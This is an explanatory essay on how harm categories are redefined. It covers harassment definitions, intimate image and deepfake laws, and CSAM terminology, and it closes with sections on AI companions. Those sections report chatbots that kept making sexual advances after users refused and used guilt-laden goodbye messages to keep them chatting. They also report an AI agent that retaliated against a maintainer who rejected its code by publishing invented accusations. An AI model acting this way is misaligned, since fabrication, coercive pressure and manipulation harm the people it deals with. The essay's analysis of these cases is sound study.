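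| What most English speakers would call the messages | About current usage | A survey, or a good dictionary |
| Whether to send the case to the team that handles abuse | Negotiation over the category | Looking at what the category is for and what happens to cases in it |
| Whether it is seriously wrong to design a product that treats lonely people in this way | Moral | Moral argument, which no definition can replace |

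Many disputes are partly about facts and partly about definitions, and it makes sense to check the facts first because they are often the easiest part to settle. The test also helps prevent a company from avoiding discussion of a complaint by calling it "just semantics" when the two sides actually disagree about what happened to the user.

### Old conduct under a new definition

If Ball is right, a judge who convicts someone under a widened definition may only be applying what the word always meant. But the defendant could not have known that. Fair notice therefore depends on what people could foresee, not on whether the meaning changed.

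The English husband who challenged his conviction for attempted rape could have foreseen the change. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), by contrast, the US Supreme Court overturned the trespass convictions of two Black students who had held a sit-in at a drugstore restaurant in South Carolina. The statute prohibited entering someone's property after being warned not to. The state's highest court had read it to also cover people who entered without being warned and then refused to leave. The Supreme Court held that the students could not have foreseen that reading.

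A platform that widens its definition of harassment should therefore judge customers' past conduct by the definition it had published at the time. The platform has a weaker claim to the same protection. It can reasonably object if a regulator penalises it under a definition nobody could have predicted, but it cannot complain that it had no notice of a definition it wrote.

The argument doesn't apply to records, because nobody loses their liberty or their account when an editor counts old complaints again under the new definition. Haslanger gives a reason to apply the new definition to them. In her view, people used the same concept of rape before and after they recognised rape in marriage, but had been wrong about what it covered. Describing the change this way lets them present it as correcting an error. A woman whose husband raped her in 1980 may want others to acknowledge it even if no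 court could have convicted him then. The same event can therefore have one classification for punishment and another in the historical record, provided the editor explains which is which and has kept the original complaint.

### When a changed category should keep its name

A familiar name is valuable mostly for reasons other than its definition. Cappelen points out that many campaigners for same-sex marriage would not have accepted the same rights under an invented word such as "zwagglebuggle", because "marriage" has effects on people that a new word lacks. A familiar name also connects current discussions with earlier ones. Users who want to complain about a chatbot will probably search for "harassment", and researchers will look for earlier work under that word.

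The same effects make a familiar name easy to exploit. A company can stop counting some kinds of harassment and then announce that harassment has fallen. The announcement is good publicity because people take harassment seriously, and they take it seriously because of the cases the company no longer counts.

Chalmers has suggested numbering neighbouring concepts, such as freedom₁ and freedom₂, so that people can study each one instead of arguing over the word. A company could date its terms in the same way, as in "harassment (2026 definition)". Cappelen doubts that such marks work for a wide audience, since hardly anyone would know what the asterisk in "terrorism*" meant. A date would help researchers compare reports, but newspapers would probably leave it out.

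People are also unlikely to adopt every newly published definition. Pinder quotes Mark Richard's view that it is very hard to get people to accept a change in what a word applies to unless something in their earlier use of the word supports it. Counting "I'm uncomfortable" as a refusal has such support, because people already treat it as one. The three-refusal rule has none, so most readers would keep understanding "harassment" in the old way.

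A changed category should therefore keep its name if it still serves the purpose people rely on it for, and if someone who never reads the definition would be mostly right about what it includes. The company can add "I'm uncomfortable" to the definition and still call the category harassment. If it wants to count only cases with three refusals, it can call them "advances after three refusals", which would be just as useful to its engineers.

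## How have lawmakers redefined intimate image abuse since AI image generators spread?

The name "revenge porn" is often misleading. A stranger who hacks an account and sells the photographs isn't taking revenge, and a woman who sent a photograph to her partner wasn't making pornography. Campaigners and lawmakers had begun to replace the name for these reasons before AI image generators added another difficulty. The abuse may now involve no real intimate photograph.

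The National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026) reports an estimate that users of Grok, the chatbot on the social platform X, generated three million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026.

### Motive, consent and harm in the name

The term "revenge porn" emphasises motive, and so did the first English offence covering it. The Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 made it a crime to disclose a private sexual photograph without the consent of the person in it, but only if whoever shared it intended to distress that person. Someone who posted the picture for money or to amuse friends did not commit the offence. The Act also excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them, so it didn't cover a deepfake that put a colleague's face on a pornographic actor's body.

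The term "non-consensual intimate images", common in American policy, emphasises consent. The official title of the US TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) refers to "nonconsensual intimate visual depictions". The term suggests no motive, but it doesn't specify what the person did not consent to, which could be taking the picture, sharing it or, with a deepfake, making it.

The term "image-based sexual abuse" emphasises the harm. Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley proposed it in "Image-Based Sexual Abuse" (2017) and defined it as the non-consensual creation or distribution of private sexual images. They classed it as a form of sexual violence that harms victims' dignity, privacy and sexual autonomy. They already had altered photographs in mind, so their concept needed little change when image generators arrived.

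English law has since adopted much of the scope of McGlynn and Rackley's term, and covers creating intimate images as well as distributing them. But its basic offences depend on consent. This makes sense because a criminal court can establish whether someone agreed more easily than it can measure a loss of dignity.

The Revenge Porn Helpline uses the term "intimate image abuse" in *New legislation criminalising the creation of synthetic sexual content announced*, but it has kept the older term "revenge porn" in its own name, probably because victims search for it.

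Lawmakers have also coined terms for fake intimate images. English law calls them "purported intimate images", and American law calls them "digital forgeries". A victim can suffer even when every viewer knows the picture is fake, but the word "forgery" suggests that the wrong lies in deceiving viewers. SWGfL, the charity that runs the helpline, tells victims that the abuse is just as significant when the content is "not real".

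The choice of term may affect the outcome of cases. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that a digital forgery is an intimate depiction of an identifiable person that someone created or altered with AI or other technology. Under the statute, a reasonable person viewing the depiction as a whole must also be unable to tell it from an authentic one. A defendant who stamped "AI-generated" across the picture could argue that nobody would mistake it for authentic. That argument is weaker in England, where the image need only appear to be a photograph.

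### What the current laws cover

In August 2026, members of the Northern Ireland Assembly received a comparison of other countries' laws as they prepared to consider new offences. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, found that a range of jurisdictions punish people for distributing sexual deepfakes of adults. A smaller but growing number also punish people for making them or asking someone else to make them. The table compares five sets of rules, drawing on Bailie's summary and the legislation.

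| Jurisdiction | Sharing | Creating | What a prosecutor must show besides lack of consent | Possession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Yes | Yes, and requesting | No motive for the basic offences, only that the defendant had no reasonable belief in consent | Not under these offences |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | No motive | Yes, and buying, saving or watching |
| United States (federal) | Yes, and threats | No | Intended or actual harm, and that the content is not a matter of public concern | No |
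| EU directive of 2024 | Yes, and threats | Only if the person also shares the image | For sharing, that serious harm is likely | No |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | No motive for creating | Yes |

South Korea has some of the strictest rules. Its law once punished people for making a sexual deepfake only if they meant to distribute it, but legislators removed that condition in 2024. Creating one now carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing or watching one carries up to three. Watching a deepfake of an adult in South Korea can therefore bring a longer sentence than publishing one can under the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which sets a maximum of two years.

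EU member states must meet the directive's minimum by June 2027, but they can go further. The Netherlands has done so by punishing production and possession with up to a year in prison.

Denmark, by contrast, had prepared amendments to its copyright rules as of August 2026 that would give people new rights over their appearance and voice in deepfakes. The wrong would be using someone's likeness without permission, whether or not the result was sexual. This would help an actor whose voice appears in a fake advertisement, but it would put the actor's complaint in the same category as that of a sexual abuse victim. Bailie notes that people still disagree about whether such rights belong in copyright law and whether anyone needs them.

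All the laws in the table protect a real person shown in the image. New South Wales has an offence that mentions a "simulated person", but the image must still represent a real person who did not consent. These offences don't cover a sexual image of an entirely invented adult, because there is no real person who could have refused consent.

### Making an image that nobody else sees

In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 replaced the 2015 offence with one that does not depend on motive. It covers anyone who intentionally shares a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state, without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The words "appears to show" extend the offence to deepfakes.

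A person who made a deepfake and kept it private still committed no offence. Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* traces this to advice from the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to Parliament, against criminalising "making". The Commission reasoned that the harm came from publishing the image, or from the victim's fear that someone would, and not from the image's existence.

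Parliament later rejected that advice. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it has been an offence since 6 February 2026 to create a purported intimate image of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in it. The offence has three features that show how Parliament drew its boundaries:

- The image must appear to be a photograph or film, so a sketch doesn't count.
- Altering an existing photograph counts only if the result appears to show something intimate, or a person, that the original did not. Brightening a nude photograph is not creating one.
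- Asking another person to make the image is a separate offence, even if nobody ever makes it and wherever in the world that person is.

The Act's wording on requests fits someone who pays a stranger on a forum to make an image. It is less clear how the wording applies when a user types a prompt and the software refuses, because no image exists and the Act refers to requests that people direct or make available to "persons". A court might treat a request to a company's chatbot as a request to the company, but Parliament doesn't seem to have settled the point.

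It is debatable whether a private image wrongs anyone. People can fantasise about a colleague or draw her naked from imagination without committing this offence, although she hasn't consented to that either. Supporters of the offence can answer that a realistic image may leak and that viewers would take it for a record of something she did. This is a good reason to treat realistic images differently from sketches, but it justifies the offence by the risk of publication, which the Law Commission had identified as the source of the harm. Anyone who thinks that making the image is itself a violation needs to explain why a detailed pencil drawing isn't one.

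Whether these changes count as adaptation, in which a concept serves its old purpose in new circumstances, depends on how one describes the purpose of the 2015 offence. If it was meant to stop people from exposing private facts, even the rule against sharing deepfakes was new, because a deepfake reveals no fact about the victim's body or sex life. If it was meant to give people control over whether others circulate sexual pictures of them, that rule is an adaptation. The second description seems better, since the victim faces the same audience however the picture was made.

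The creation offence is harder to justify as adaptation, because the person who makes the image may never show it to anyone. It is closer to amelioration, because Parliament decided that people should also have a say in whether such a picture of them is made. That may be the right decision now that making one takes seconds, but it needs a separate argument.

Motive also still matters in English law. Under Schedule 13 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, secretly taking an intimate photograph without consent would be a minor offence, but doing it to humiliate the person or for sexual gratification would carry up to two years in prison. Prosecutors no longer need to prove motive to show that there was an offence, but it affects how serious the offence is. These provisions had not come into force by July 2026.

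### Tools that make the images

Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 has also made it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which seems to include AI model files. The maximum sentence is three years. If a company commits the offence, a director who agreed to or connived in its conduct is also guilty.

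A developer can't avoid liability just by denying that purpose, because a court asks whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the developer made or supplied the tool for that use. An app that advertises its ability to undress women would clearly count. A general image generator that blocks nudity probably would not. The outcome is much harder to predict for a general image generator whose supplier knows that thousands of people use it to undress others.

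The definition of this offence doesn't mention consent. Suppose a company sells an app to consenting couples who want sexual pictures of themselves. Because the app is a generator of purported intimate images, the company would have to rely on the defence that it took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the app to depict anyone without consent. The change makes sense because someone who makes a tool, unlike someone who makes a single image, doesn't know whom the images will show. But it also means that the company has to prove its defence, rather than the prosecutor having to disprove it.

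In October 2026, three and a half months after the offence took effect, the Home Office published police guidance titled *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*. The guidance has no statutory force, so developers will learn what the offence covers mainly from court decisions.

### From "child pornography" to "child sexual abuse material"

Many courts and officials now say "child sexual abuse material", or CSAM, instead of "child pornography" for a similar reason, because "pornography" suggests entertainment, while the images usually record a crime against a child. In a footnote to *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge John Z. Lee (2026) explained his court's choice of the newer term by citing another federal appeals court, which had said in 2023 that it "accurately reflects what is depicted". He also noted that the US Department of Justice prefers it. Federal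 statutes still define "child pornography", so American judges changed the name without changing what the law covers.

The reason for the new name applies less well to wholly synthetic images, because nobody abused a child to take them. Judges still call them "virtual" CSAM. The difference between real and synthetic images matters in American law because the Supreme Court allowed governments to ban child pornography mainly on the ground that producing it harms real children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show minors.

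American prosecutors have to classify an AI-generated image by whom it shows. If it depicts an identifiable child, they can use the child pornography statutes. If no such child exists, they can use a federal obscenity statute that doesn't require a real child, but they must prove that the image is obscene.

*Ashcroft* remains binding. In *Anderegg*, prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with producing, distributing and possessing obscene AI-generated images of fictional children, and with sending some to a minor. A trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, relying on *Ashcroft* and on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects people who keep obscene material in their homes. The government cited *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), which lets a state punish home possession of material that shows actual children.

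On 25 August 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. Lee wrote that the technology has complicated the lines the Supreme Court drew, but that only that Court can redraw them. The ruling is narrow, and the other charges remain. In January 2026, another court had refused the same protection to a defendant who carried such images on his phone in a diner.

Critics want the Supreme Court to reconsider. PACT, a group that campaigns against child exploitation, argues in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* that prosecutors can't readily tell synthetic images from real ones. Lyons (2026) argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the justices of 2002 could not have imagined such material at the present scale. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the US clearing house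 for reports of child exploitation linked about 4,700 reports to generative AI in 2023 and 400,000 in 2025.

Another argument is that these images may not be wholly synthetic. According to The Daily Wire's *You Can't Be Charged For Possessing AI Child Porn, Court Rules*, Lee noted that researchers have found real abuse images in the data used to train image generators. That could connect a new image with a past crime, although the government did not develop the point in its appeal. In November 2026, Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, was still calling on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

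British law doesn't face the same problem because it classifies the images by appearance. Since 1994 it has covered "pseudo-photographs" of children, which only look like photographs. Gullon-Scott (2026) observes in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the constitutional framework behind the American ruling has no real counterpart in Britain. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 uses the term "CSA image" but defines it through older categories, including pseudo-photographs. The Act also creates an offence covering tools that generate such images. The offence includes possessing such a tool and carries up to five years in prison, but it had not come into force by August 2026.

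### Objections about free expression and vagueness

*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes Congress for passing the Act with minimal debate despite serious concerns about free speech and due process. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Act doesn't define "knowingly" or "publish". If sending a picture to one friend counts as publishing it, the offence covers far more conduct than if only public posting counts.

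The Act's own conditions partly answer the objection. For a deepfake of an adult, a prosecutor must prove four things under the TAKE IT DOWN Act:

- The person depicted did not consent to its publication.
- That person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting.
- What it depicts is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication caused it.

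A journalist who publishes a fake to expose a smear campaign could rely on the public-concern condition. The phrase is vague, but American courts have interpreted similar language for decades. The harm requirement also excludes cases that English law would include, such as a private exchange that was not meant to hurt anyone and that the victim never learns about.

These conditions protect a defendant in court, but they do little for someone whose post a platform deletes. The Act also requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this. Because a platform risks a penalty for leaving up an unlawful picture but is not liable for removing a lawful one in good faith, its safest course is to delete whatever people complain about. In May 2026, Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a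 dozen websites.

Supporters can reply that a platform can restore a wrongly deleted picture, but a victim can't recall copies that have spread. That is a good reason to act quickly, but it doesn't explain why platforms should face no consequence for careless removals. The critics' case is stronger on this point than in their objections to the criminal offence.

Bans on tools raise a similar problem. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, and xAI, which makes Grok, sued to block it in July 2026. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, thinks people should shun those who use such apps but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional. On this view, a badly drafted ban also lets a company with a poor record present itself as a defender of free speech.

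The British offence avoids some of this criticism because it depends on what a reasonable person would think the tool is for, and because developers who took reasonable precautions have a defence. But developers cannot know in advance exactly which precautions a court will consider sufficient, so a cautious one may block lawful uses, such as medical illustrations or pictures that adults make of themselves.

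The British offence of creating an image also has a vague element. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving a "reasonable excuse", which the Act doesn't define. A list of excuses would give people better notice, but it would leave out any that nobody had foreseen. As a compromise, Parliament kept the phrase open and required the government to publish a review of how it works by early 2028.

### Images that need not be intimate

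Until recently, intimate image abuse laws covered only nudity, sexual acts and similar subjects. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also makes it an offence to share a "semen-defaced image". The underlying picture can be an ordinary portrait, and the semen can be real or added with software. The older offences didn't cover these images because nothing in the portrait is intimate. Parliament named the particular act rather than broadening the meaning of "intimate". This makes it fairly clear what is forbidden, but the offence is narrow, so lawmakers will have to act again when somebody invents another way to degrade a photograph.

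On 2 December 2026 the government opened an eight-week consultation on a broader category, online image abuse (Ministry of Justice, *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse*, 2026). The working definition covers the misuse of a picture of a woman or girl online to demean, sexualise, threaten or otherwise harm her. The picture can be "real, altered, synthetic or avatar-based", and it need not be intimate. Examples include reposting an ordinary photograph from a woman's social media account with degrading comments and sharing pictures from smart glasses to shame someone.

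The definition is sensible for gathering evidence. If officials asked only about intimate images, they would hear only about harms they already recognise, and victims of new ones would have nowhere to report them. Because the definition mentions avatars, someone like Nina Patel, whose harassers photographed her avatar in virtual reality, could also respond.

The same words would make a poor criminal offence. "Otherwise cause harm" has no obvious limit, and a rude caption under a photograph of a female minister could demean her. The definition also leaves out men and boys, whom the existing intimate image offences protect. Using one name for both a mocking caption and a sexual deepfake would risk concept creep, the gradual spread of harm words to new and milder cases.

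Another reason lawmakers can't simply delete the word "intimate" from the existing offences is that people constantly share ordinary photographs of one another without asking, at weddings and football matches for example, and almost nobody thinks this is abuse. When a picture is sexual, lack of consent is enough to make sharing it wrong, because people normally expect to decide who sees such pictures. If the law also covered non-sexual pictures, it would need another way to separate abuse from ordinary sharing. The working definition relies on what the images are used for, which brings back something like the motive test of 2015 and the difficulty of proving what the sender wanted.

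Since 6 November 2026, it has also been an offence in England and Wales to possess or publish pornography that realistically depicts strangulation, or in which adults play children under sixteen. The performers may all have consented, but according to the Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) guidance, the government is concerned that such material normalises conduct that is harmful or illegal in real life. The US Supreme Court rejected a comparable argument about virtual images in *Ashcroft*. Counting these offences as intimate image abuse would hide the difference between harm to the people shown and harm that may follow from watching the material.

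Images that are degrading but not intimate could also be dealt with outside criminal law. Janaya Walker, of the End Violence Against Women Coalition, welcomed the consultation but asked the government to look at civil claims and platform regulation too. These options would suit the milder cases. A court can use a fairly loose definition when ordering someone to take down a reposted photograph, because a mistaken order would remove the picture without giving the poster a criminal record.

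## Can an AI system harass, abuse or exploit someone, or be abused itself?

Every intimate image offence has a human defendant who made the picture, shared it or supplied the tool, but when a companion chatbot makes unwanted sexual advances, no person wrote the messages. The best-known study of such complaints shows how much the definition of harassment affects whether these advances count.

### What Replika's users reported

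Namvarpour and colleagues collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika from the US Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They discarded very short reviews because they lacked context, and reviews longer than 68 tokens (about fifty words) to limit the cost of processing the rest with an OpenAI model. They then used a sentiment detection program to select 35,105 negative reviews.

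Two annotators labelled whether each of 500 reviews complained of online sexual harassment. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.994, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On a similar measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.799 against the annotators and GPT-4 scored 0.837. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the full set because it was cheaper, and it flagged 1,040 reviews. The annotators checked all of these and rejected 240, leaving 800. The researchers report no such check on the roughly 34,000 reviews the model did not flag, so the number of complaints it missed is unknown.

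The table shows what the 800 reviews described. A review could fall under more than one heading.

| What the review described | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment, with too little detail to classify further | 317 | 39.6% |
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual pictures, or requests for the user's own | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
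| Settings, downvotes or commands that failed to stop it | 85 | 10.6% |
| Sexual conversation almost as soon as the user had started | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role play | 23 | 2.9% |

One user had chosen the "brother" setting to avoid advances but still received them. In 111 reviews, people worried about privacy or children using the app, and some believed the chatbot when it claimed to be watching them through the camera. Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors. Agreement on these finer headings was lower than on the first question, with kappas between 0.64 and 1.0 in the final round.

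Complaints rose around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies, and peaked that December at just under 3% of the month's reviews. They fell after Italy's data protection authority intervened in early 2023 and Luka, the company behind Replika, restricted sexual features. The timing doesn't prove the cause, but it suggests that the advances depended a good deal on what Luka chose to build.

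### From intention to effect

Namvarpour and colleagues describe online sexual harassment in their background section as "intentional behaviours" that harm others, but the definition they gave their annotators doesn't mention intention. It covers any unwanted sexual behaviour that uses digital content and makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. They don't explain why intention is missing when they give this definition, though they later list intent among the differences between human and AI harassment.

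Dropping intention from the definition of harassment made the count possible. Nobody can tell from a fifty-word review what anyone at Luka intended, and the chatbot may have had no intentions at all, so under a definition that required it the total could have been zero. The 800 reviews are evidence that many people reported experiences like those of harassment victims, but not that a chatbot is able to harass someone, because the new definition had already settled that.

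App reviews have other limits. They don't show how many users had no such trouble, and people with a grievance are more likely to write a review. Without the chat log, a reader can't check whether the user had asked for a flirtatious character. Reviews give no reliable information about age or sex, and they are too short to show whether the distress lasted. The quotations also aren't in the users' exact words, because the researchers reworded them so that nobody could trace the reviewers through a search engine.

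Namvarpour and colleagues use these results to define a new category, AI-induced sexual harassment, which covers unwanted and inappropriate sexual behaviour by an AI system that creates a hostile environment, violates a user's boundaries or causes distress. They think it differs from human harassment partly because it arises inadvertently, from biased algorithms, flawed training data and faulty design. That explanation does not fit the 93 reviews about subscriptions well. A blurred underwear picture followed by a price looks like a sales feature, and somebody at the company presumably approved it. Nobody there chose to send it to a particular user who had said no, but sending such pictures to users in general would still have been intentional.

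### An agent that attacked a software maintainer

There are at least three ways to deal with harassment that lacks a wrongdoer: define harassment by its effect, treat the company as the harasser, or give the conduct its own category. All three work reasonably well for Replika, which has a single owner, but are harder to apply to a case from February 2026.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. He rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to take responsibility for new code. As Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". It presented invented details as facts. In a second post, it listed "Fight back" among the lessons of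 the episode.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for setting up AI agents that act online with little supervision. According to activity records Shambaugh later compiled, the agent published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of uninterrupted work, so a human was probably not typing. The agent's anonymous operator eventually came forward and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

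A definition of harassment based on effect works poorly here because Shambaugh coped rather well. He wrote that he could handle a blog post and that angry AI agents were "funny, almost endearing", although he thought terror was the appropriate response to what they might do next. He had recognised at once that the author was an AI, had already removed his personal information from data brokers, and had time to publish a reply. The same post about a more fragile person would have caused much more distress. If harassment depends on how the target actually feels, Shambaugh's composure counts in favour of whoever was responsible. English equality law partly avoids this problem because its test also includes whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect.

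A sexual advance after a refusal is wrong in almost any circumstances, but criticism can be legitimate even though every bad review is unwanted and may humiliate someone. To separate the attack on Shambaugh from legitimate complaint, a definition has to include features of the conduct, such as the invented facts, the search through his personal information and the attempt to pressure him into accepting the code. Attempting to pressure someone sounds like intent, but we can say that a chess program is trying to win without supposing that it wants anything. The agent was trying to get its code accepted in that thin sense, though it may have lacked the malice or contempt of a human harasser. A rule could require this thin kind of intent without addressing malice or contempt.

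Treating the company as the harasser works much better for Replika. Luka designed the product, used flirtation to advertise it and received the complaints. Namvarpour and colleagues point to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault and covers medically recognised psychological harm. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The researchers also rely on a proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn.

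MJ Rathbun had no company of that kind behind it. Its operator had switched between models from several providers, so no provider could see everything the agent was doing. *The bot that bit back* (2026), from the Berlin internet institute HIIG, distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce harmful statements. It suggests that the second may suit cases where no human decided what the agent would write. In this case, that responsibility would likely fall on the operator, who by their own account answered the agent's questions with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me".

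It is less clear whether the operator should have foreseen the attack. The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down, but also not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. Such an ordinary-looking file gave the operator little warning, which helps their case, though the next operator will find it harder to use the same excuse. The operator's later conduct is easier to judge. They knew about the post, told the agent only that it should "act more professional", and left it running for six days.

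An essay from Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, suggests that society may sometimes want to hold adaptive agents themselves responsible. This case shows how little that might achieve. MJ Rathbun apologised in the discussion thread and in a blog post but kept submitting code elsewhere, and the attack stayed online. Deleting the agent's accounts would have protected people, but a copy could have opened new ones the next day. Holding someone responsible can deter others or compensate the victim only if somebody with something to lose is involved.

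The third option, a separate category for harassment by AI systems, would require an editor to decide whether a machine or a person was behind the attack. Shambaugh had the operator's statement, the activity records and the personality file, and still gave a one-in-four chance to explanations that involve a human. Most victims would know far less, but they may not need to know which it was. Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference to the people attacked whether a few bad actors direct many agents or poorly supervised agents go astray. The distinction matters a great deal to a court, which can establish the facts after someone has filed the complaint.

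The first option, with a reasonable-person test and some description of the conduct, therefore seems the best basis for the category, with responsibility investigated separately. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) roughly follows this pattern. It describes an "accusatory" post and doesn't call it harassment. But it lists MJ Rathbun alongside its unknown operator as a deployer, which makes the agent responsible for deploying itself.

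### Unfair bargains and vulnerable people

Exploitation requires someone who benefits, and when a chatbot persuades a lonely user to keep chatting, that is the company running it. Philosophers disagree about what would make the company's gain exploitative.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), most accounts of exploitation require something unfair in the bargain, even if the victim ends up better off. The usual example is a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker would rather pay than die, so both sides gain. The unfairness can't be that the seller takes most of the gain, because if the hiker values staying alive at a million dollars, 99.9% of the benefit goes to the hiker.

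In *Exploitation* (1996), Alan Wertheimer argued that the unfairness of an exploitative deal lies in its price. He compared the actual price with what the goods would fetch in a competitive market where neither side was under undue pressure or lacked important information. Nobody would pay $1,000 for water in such a market. John Locke had made a similar point in the seventeenth century about a merchant who normally sells anchors for £100 but charges a ship in distress £5,000.

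By this standard, a companion app that charges every user the same competitive fee doesn't exploit the lonely ones, however much they need it. An app that detected attachment in a user's messages and raised that user's price would be doing what Locke's merchant did. The test is hard to apply to cases in between. After two years of conversation, a user can't buy the same companion from a competitor, so there is no market price to compare with the app's fee. Some apps also earn money from advertisements, and it is hard to say what a fair price would be for ten more minutes of a user's time.

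Mikhail Valdman's account of exploitation relies less on markets. *Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause* (2014) summarises it as the view that wrongful exploitation is extracting excessive benefits from someone who cannot reasonably refuse. Most users can refuse by closing the app, so the account would cover only those so dependent that it would be unreasonable to expect them to leave.

Other philosophers think exploitation doesn't require an unfair price. Robert Goodin argued in the 1980s that people who have power over someone vulnerable have a duty to protect that person, and that they exploit the person if they take advantage of the vulnerability instead. Nicholas Vrousalis argues in "Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination" (2013) that exploiting people is a way of enriching oneself by dominating them. On either view, a company could exploit a customer even if the subscription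 is cheap and the customer is happy with it.

Companies that run companion apps have an unusual kind of power over their users. When Replika removed its erotic role play, some users reacted with something like grief. The company could change the character of someone's partner overnight without asking, and the user could do nothing about it. This power is close to what political philosophers call domination, and it exists whether or not the company misuses it.

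These accounts of exploitation can easily cover too much, since doctors, dating services and undertakers all make money from people in need. A plausible distinction is between meeting a need and using it to pressure the person. A dating app that finds someone a partner meets the need, even though it loses a customer as a result. An AI companion that makes its user feel guilty about going to bed is using their need for company to keep them as a customer.

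### What happens when users say goodbye

Some companion apps use emotional manipulation when users try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps by having GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. Across five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none, so a companion chatbot can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulation.

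They then ran experiments. In one, 1,161 people chatted for fifteen minutes with a companion based on GPT-4 and then sent a farewell. The companion replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read one of these replies and judged the fictional company behind it.

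| Tactic | Reply in the experiments | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent after the goodbye | How far the company deserves to be sued (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 17 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 31 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 20 |
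| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 17 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going", while grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 37 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. A sixth tactic, ignoring the farewell, appeared in 3% and was not part of the experiments.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra replies to the chatbot's other messages, as people wrote back to complain. People who stayed longer were not enjoying themselves more. Among 250 conversations that continued, over two-fifths of participants answered politely, and three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. One told the pleading chatbot that it had "been more than enough". These repeated requests to leave are the study's best evidence that the messages worked against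 what people wanted.

The experiment is weaker evidence about attachment, because the participants were paid and had known the chatbot for only fifteen minutes. Guilt played no measurable part, as the researchers had expected after such a short acquaintance, and a further experiment found that the "one more thing" message worked equally well after five minutes. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might be much more susceptible to guilt, or might have learned to ignore it. The audit also doesn't show that any company chose these replies. A model could have learned to produce them from human conversation or users' feedback, without being instructed to.

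If exploitation means taking advantage of someone's special vulnerability, the most effective message is the hardest to call exploitation. "One more thing" appeals to curiosity, which everyone has, and participants objected to it no more than to the neutral reply. "I exist solely for you" held people for less than half as long, but it fits the vulnerability account far better because it would have the most force with users who are lonely or attached. A company that judged its chatbot only by complaints would remove that message and keep the more effective one.

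Some of these replies also resemble abuse. On Reddit, participants compared the chatbot with possessive former partners, including one who had threatened suicide. If a companion pleads or threatens every night, its messages could be abuse, because the user has come to trust it, and also exploitation, because the company profits. A single such message after 15 minutes is unpleasant, but "abuse" normally implies betraying an existing relationship.

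### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

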